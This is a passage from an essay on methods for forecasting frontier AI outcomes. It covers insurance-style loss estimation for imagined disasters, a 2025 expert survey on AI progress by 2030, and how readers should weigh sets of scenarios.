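The proposal builds on an American programme that requires insurers to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. Insurers can't learn about such attacks from past claims, because nothing like them has happened. Frontier AI poses a similar problem, and Carpenter and colleagues add that analysts haven't thought of many of the possible disasters. Each new story describes one of these disasters so that someone can estimate it.

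Detailed stories can seem more likely than they are, especially to the people who write them. Having someone else estimate the probabilities should help. An underwriter with no stake in the story can read about a global catastrophe and conclude that its probability is close to zero. The process could therefore reduce exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers.

But insurers in the American programme are mainly asked to estimate how much an attack would cost, not how likely it is, so the programme is a better precedent for estimating losses than for estimating probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues also concede that nobody can check estimates of imagined events against reality. In their mathematical model, errors in the estimated losses average out to zero, so they make the final figure less precise but don't bias it. This assumption is generous, because if vivid stories make most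 underwriters overestimate the danger, further stories will add to the error instead of cancelling it.

To produce a useful number, the underwriters also have to estimate the chance of any disaster roughly like the one described, not the chance of that exact story. If two stories describe overlapping disasters, the organisation can't simply add their probabilities, because it would count some disasters twice.

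### Asking experts to weigh the scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, used a simpler method in 2025. It asked a panel of more than 300 experts how likely each of three short descriptions of AI in 2030 was. In slow progress, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. In rapid progress, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. Moderate progress lies in between. The average expert gave 28% to slow progress and 23% to rapid progress, which leaves about half for moderate progress.

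These three scenarios have an advantage over most sets because the institute asked which one would *best match* the world. Every possible future therefore belongs to one of the three, and the percentages add up to 100. If a set instead had five detailed stories, most futures would match none of them.

The numbers are harder to interpret, however, because the institute asked what share of its own panel would choose each description at the end of 2030. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 23% chance that everybody will choose rapid progress and otherwise nobody will, while another is certain that 23% of the panel will choose it. Both would answer 23%, although the first is unsure how fast AI will improve and the second is sure that people will disagree about it. The 23% is therefore only roughly a probability of rapid progress.

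The descriptions also combine several achievements. If AI outperforms every programmer by 2030 but writes dull novels and cures no diseases, panel members may disagree about whether that is moderate or rapid progress. Short descriptions that cover everything leave this kind of ambiguity. A longer story gives a clearer picture of one future, but an expert can't sensibly assign it a probability of 23%.

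### What a set leaves to its readers

Publishing a set of scenarios corrects the impression that its authors foresee only one future. A newspaper would find it hard to report that the Centre for Future Generations had predicted a single date for superintelligence, as several newspapers reported of AI Futures Project. Two endings to the same story do this less well. Both endings of *AI 2027* share an early date and fast progress, so readers who doubted the date had no scenario with a later one to consider.

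Without probabilities, readers have to weigh the scenarios themselves. If they weight the scenarios equally, their forecast depends on how the author divided the possibilities. Suppose a set has a slow, a moderate and a fast scenario, and the author splits the fast one in two because it could end well or badly. The weight on fast progress rises from a third to a half without any new evidence about AI. Other readers may choose the middle scenario because it looks safe, or the most alarming one because it is easiest to remember.

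Authors can prevent much of this by giving probabilities, but only if they include the futures they didn't write about. The five varied scenarios from the author with four drivers had about a 19% chance of including the real outcome. If she divided 100% among the five, she would make each look more than five times as likely as she believes it is. Her table needs a sixth row for "none of these", at 81%.
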